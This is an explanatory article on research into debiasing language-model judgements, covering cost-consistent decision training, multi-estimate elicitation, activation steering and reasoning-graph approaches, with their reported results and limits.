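Yamin and colleagues took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure, and turned each into a short description. One described a 27-year-old student who had passed none of nine courses. They asked the model five times how likely the student was to drop out, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same description and asked for both a probability and a decision on whether to offer academic support. If unnecessary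 support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.09. They used five pairs of costs and presented them in eight ways, including as insurance and as bets.

This separates two errors that a test of the final decision would mix up. A model may change its probability when it sees the costs, or it may choose an action that its own probability rules out. Without a chain of thought, the untrained models made the second error in between a quarter and a half of their decisions. Their probabilities also shifted by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 when the costs appeared, after allowing for the slight variation in a model's answers to the same question.

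Yamin and colleagues trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before it saw the costs, and to choose the action with the lowest expected cost given that probability. They did not teach the models the correct probabilities. Some versions learned to give only the probability and the decision, and others learned to write out the calculation. In the versions that gave short answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and decisions improved for every model.

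The training's effect on decisions carried over to new subjects better than to new ways of presenting the costs. Yamin and colleagues kept five datasets out of training. For five of the six models with short answers, the rate of wrong decisions on these subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. But when training had left out a whole class of presentation, such as bets and trades, the models still chose wrongly 16 to 43 per cent of the time on that class. By contrast, a new presentation hardly affected the models' probabilities, while a new subject doubled or tripled the shift in them, though the shift stayed smaller than before training.

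Models usually decided most consistently when they wrote out the calculation. When they did, three of the larger models chose wrongly in fewer than 2 per cent of cases with familiar presentations. But with unfamiliar classes of presentation, three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions did with step-by-step reasoning.

In half the problems, Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that the support takes 45 minutes. The model was then supposed to give its probability, say what was missing and decline to decide. Untrained models answering directly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11 to 43 per cent of problems. Always answering that nothing was missing would have been right half the time. After training, one model was right 85 per cent of the time and the other five at least 93 per cent.

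These models became good at detecting missing costs but still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 per cent of the complete problems. Yamin and colleagues therefore had one trained model check for missing costs and pass complete problems to another, which wrote out the calculation. For five of the six models, this combination handled 88 to 99 per cent of problems correctly.

The training removes one bad influence on belief, but Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure coherence, not accuracy. If a model had judged the student only by his age, the training would have taught it to stand by that judgement. The experiments also cover only small models and choices between two actions, so larger models might gain less.

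### Asking for several estimates

Other researchers try to correct particular biases. One method is based on experiments in which people improved their accuracy by averaging repeated guesses. Suppose each of five guesses is typically wrong by 10. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically wrong by about 9.6, barely better than a single guess. If an anchor raises every guess by 20, it raises the average by 20 too.

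*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested the method by asking models for five estimates in one response, with a weight for each. In one question, Tomasz hikes nearly every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees, and the model had to estimate how likely he was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2 per cent when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent. These estimates were not independent, because the model wrote them in sequence with the earlier ones in its context.

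Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, on models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one effect exceeded the minimum size he had set for it to matter. That effect was an increase in gpt-oss-120b's error when it was told that an event had happened and then asked for the event's probability, which should have been 100 per cent. The error probably grew because no estimate can exceed 100 per cent, so spreading the estimates out can only lower their average.

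In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.05 to 3.88 percentage points. Using the weights to average estimates that a model had already given changed the same errors by less than 0.07 points, so the increase in error came from the request, which changed the estimates themselves. When models were asked to answer on a smaller scale, their answers matched percentages from the question much less often, which looks like less anchoring, but their probabilities were further from the correct ones. A short step-by-step calculation worked better, bringing the error on these problems close to zero.

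### Changing a model's internal numbers

Activation steering is a method that alters a model's internal numbers while it answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried it on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They prepared pairs of prompts that differed only in their advice about a mental shortcut. For example, one said that similar past cases are a reliable guide, and the other said that they are not. They averaged the internal numbers for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, v, is the direction in which the numbers move when a prompt encourages the shortcut. They then pushed the numbers the other way:

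h′ = h − αv

Here h stands for the numbers at one stage of the model's processing, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 26 to 32 per cent. If 50 in 100 responses had been biased before, about 35 still would be.

The side effects depended on the model. Llama's average score on 25 other tests fell by less than 1 percentage point. Qwen needed a much stronger intervention to correct judgement biases such as anchoring, and its average score fell by 19 points.

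A control experiment raises a more serious doubt, because pushing the numbers in a random direction also reduced bias. The directions that Huang and colleagues calculated did only 1.6 per cent better, and a direction calculated for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with the particular bias. Perhaps a push in any direction disturbs a model enough to make it respond less to everything in the prompt, including the misleading part. Qwen's lower scores on other tests would fit that explanation.

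Huang and colleagues also tried adding a warning against bias to the prompt. Without it, the models chose whichever option came first in 77 to 79 per cent of cases, compared with about 37 per cent by chance. The warning greatly reduced this tendency, but it lowered their accuracy on biases of judgement by 4.4 per cent, much as a summary of human errors had backfired in the economics experiments.

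### Better reasons or only better answers

The program that picks the longest option on a medical exam and is right 80 per cent of the time should answer every question if its confidence target is 0.75, and none if the target is 0.9. That would be honest, but any answers it gave would still rest on the length of the options.

If designers trained the program to ignore the stakes, it would report 0.8 whether a mistake would lose someone a penny or kill them, but it would still base its answer only on length. If it made five estimates, all five would also rely on length. Steering might weaken the influence of length, but it would not make the program consider the patient's symptoms, and the program could easily end up with no reason for its answers.

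If the program worked as OSCAR does, its graph would record "this is the longest option" as the reason for each diagnosis. An examiner who found that length did not predict the right answer on a new exam could enter that as a defeater, and the program would withdraw every diagnosis that depended on length. This is the only one of these remedies that would let her find the fault by reading the program's reasons. Someone would still have to correct the fault by supplying rules that connect symptoms to diseases.

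An agent can get better reasons for its beliefs only by using evidence that it was ignoring or did not have. The step-by-step calculation in Jhang's experiments is a small example, since it makes the answer depend on the figures in the question. Noticing that a cost is missing is also a useful start, because the agent can then ask for it. Yamin and colleagues leave teaching models to do this for future work.
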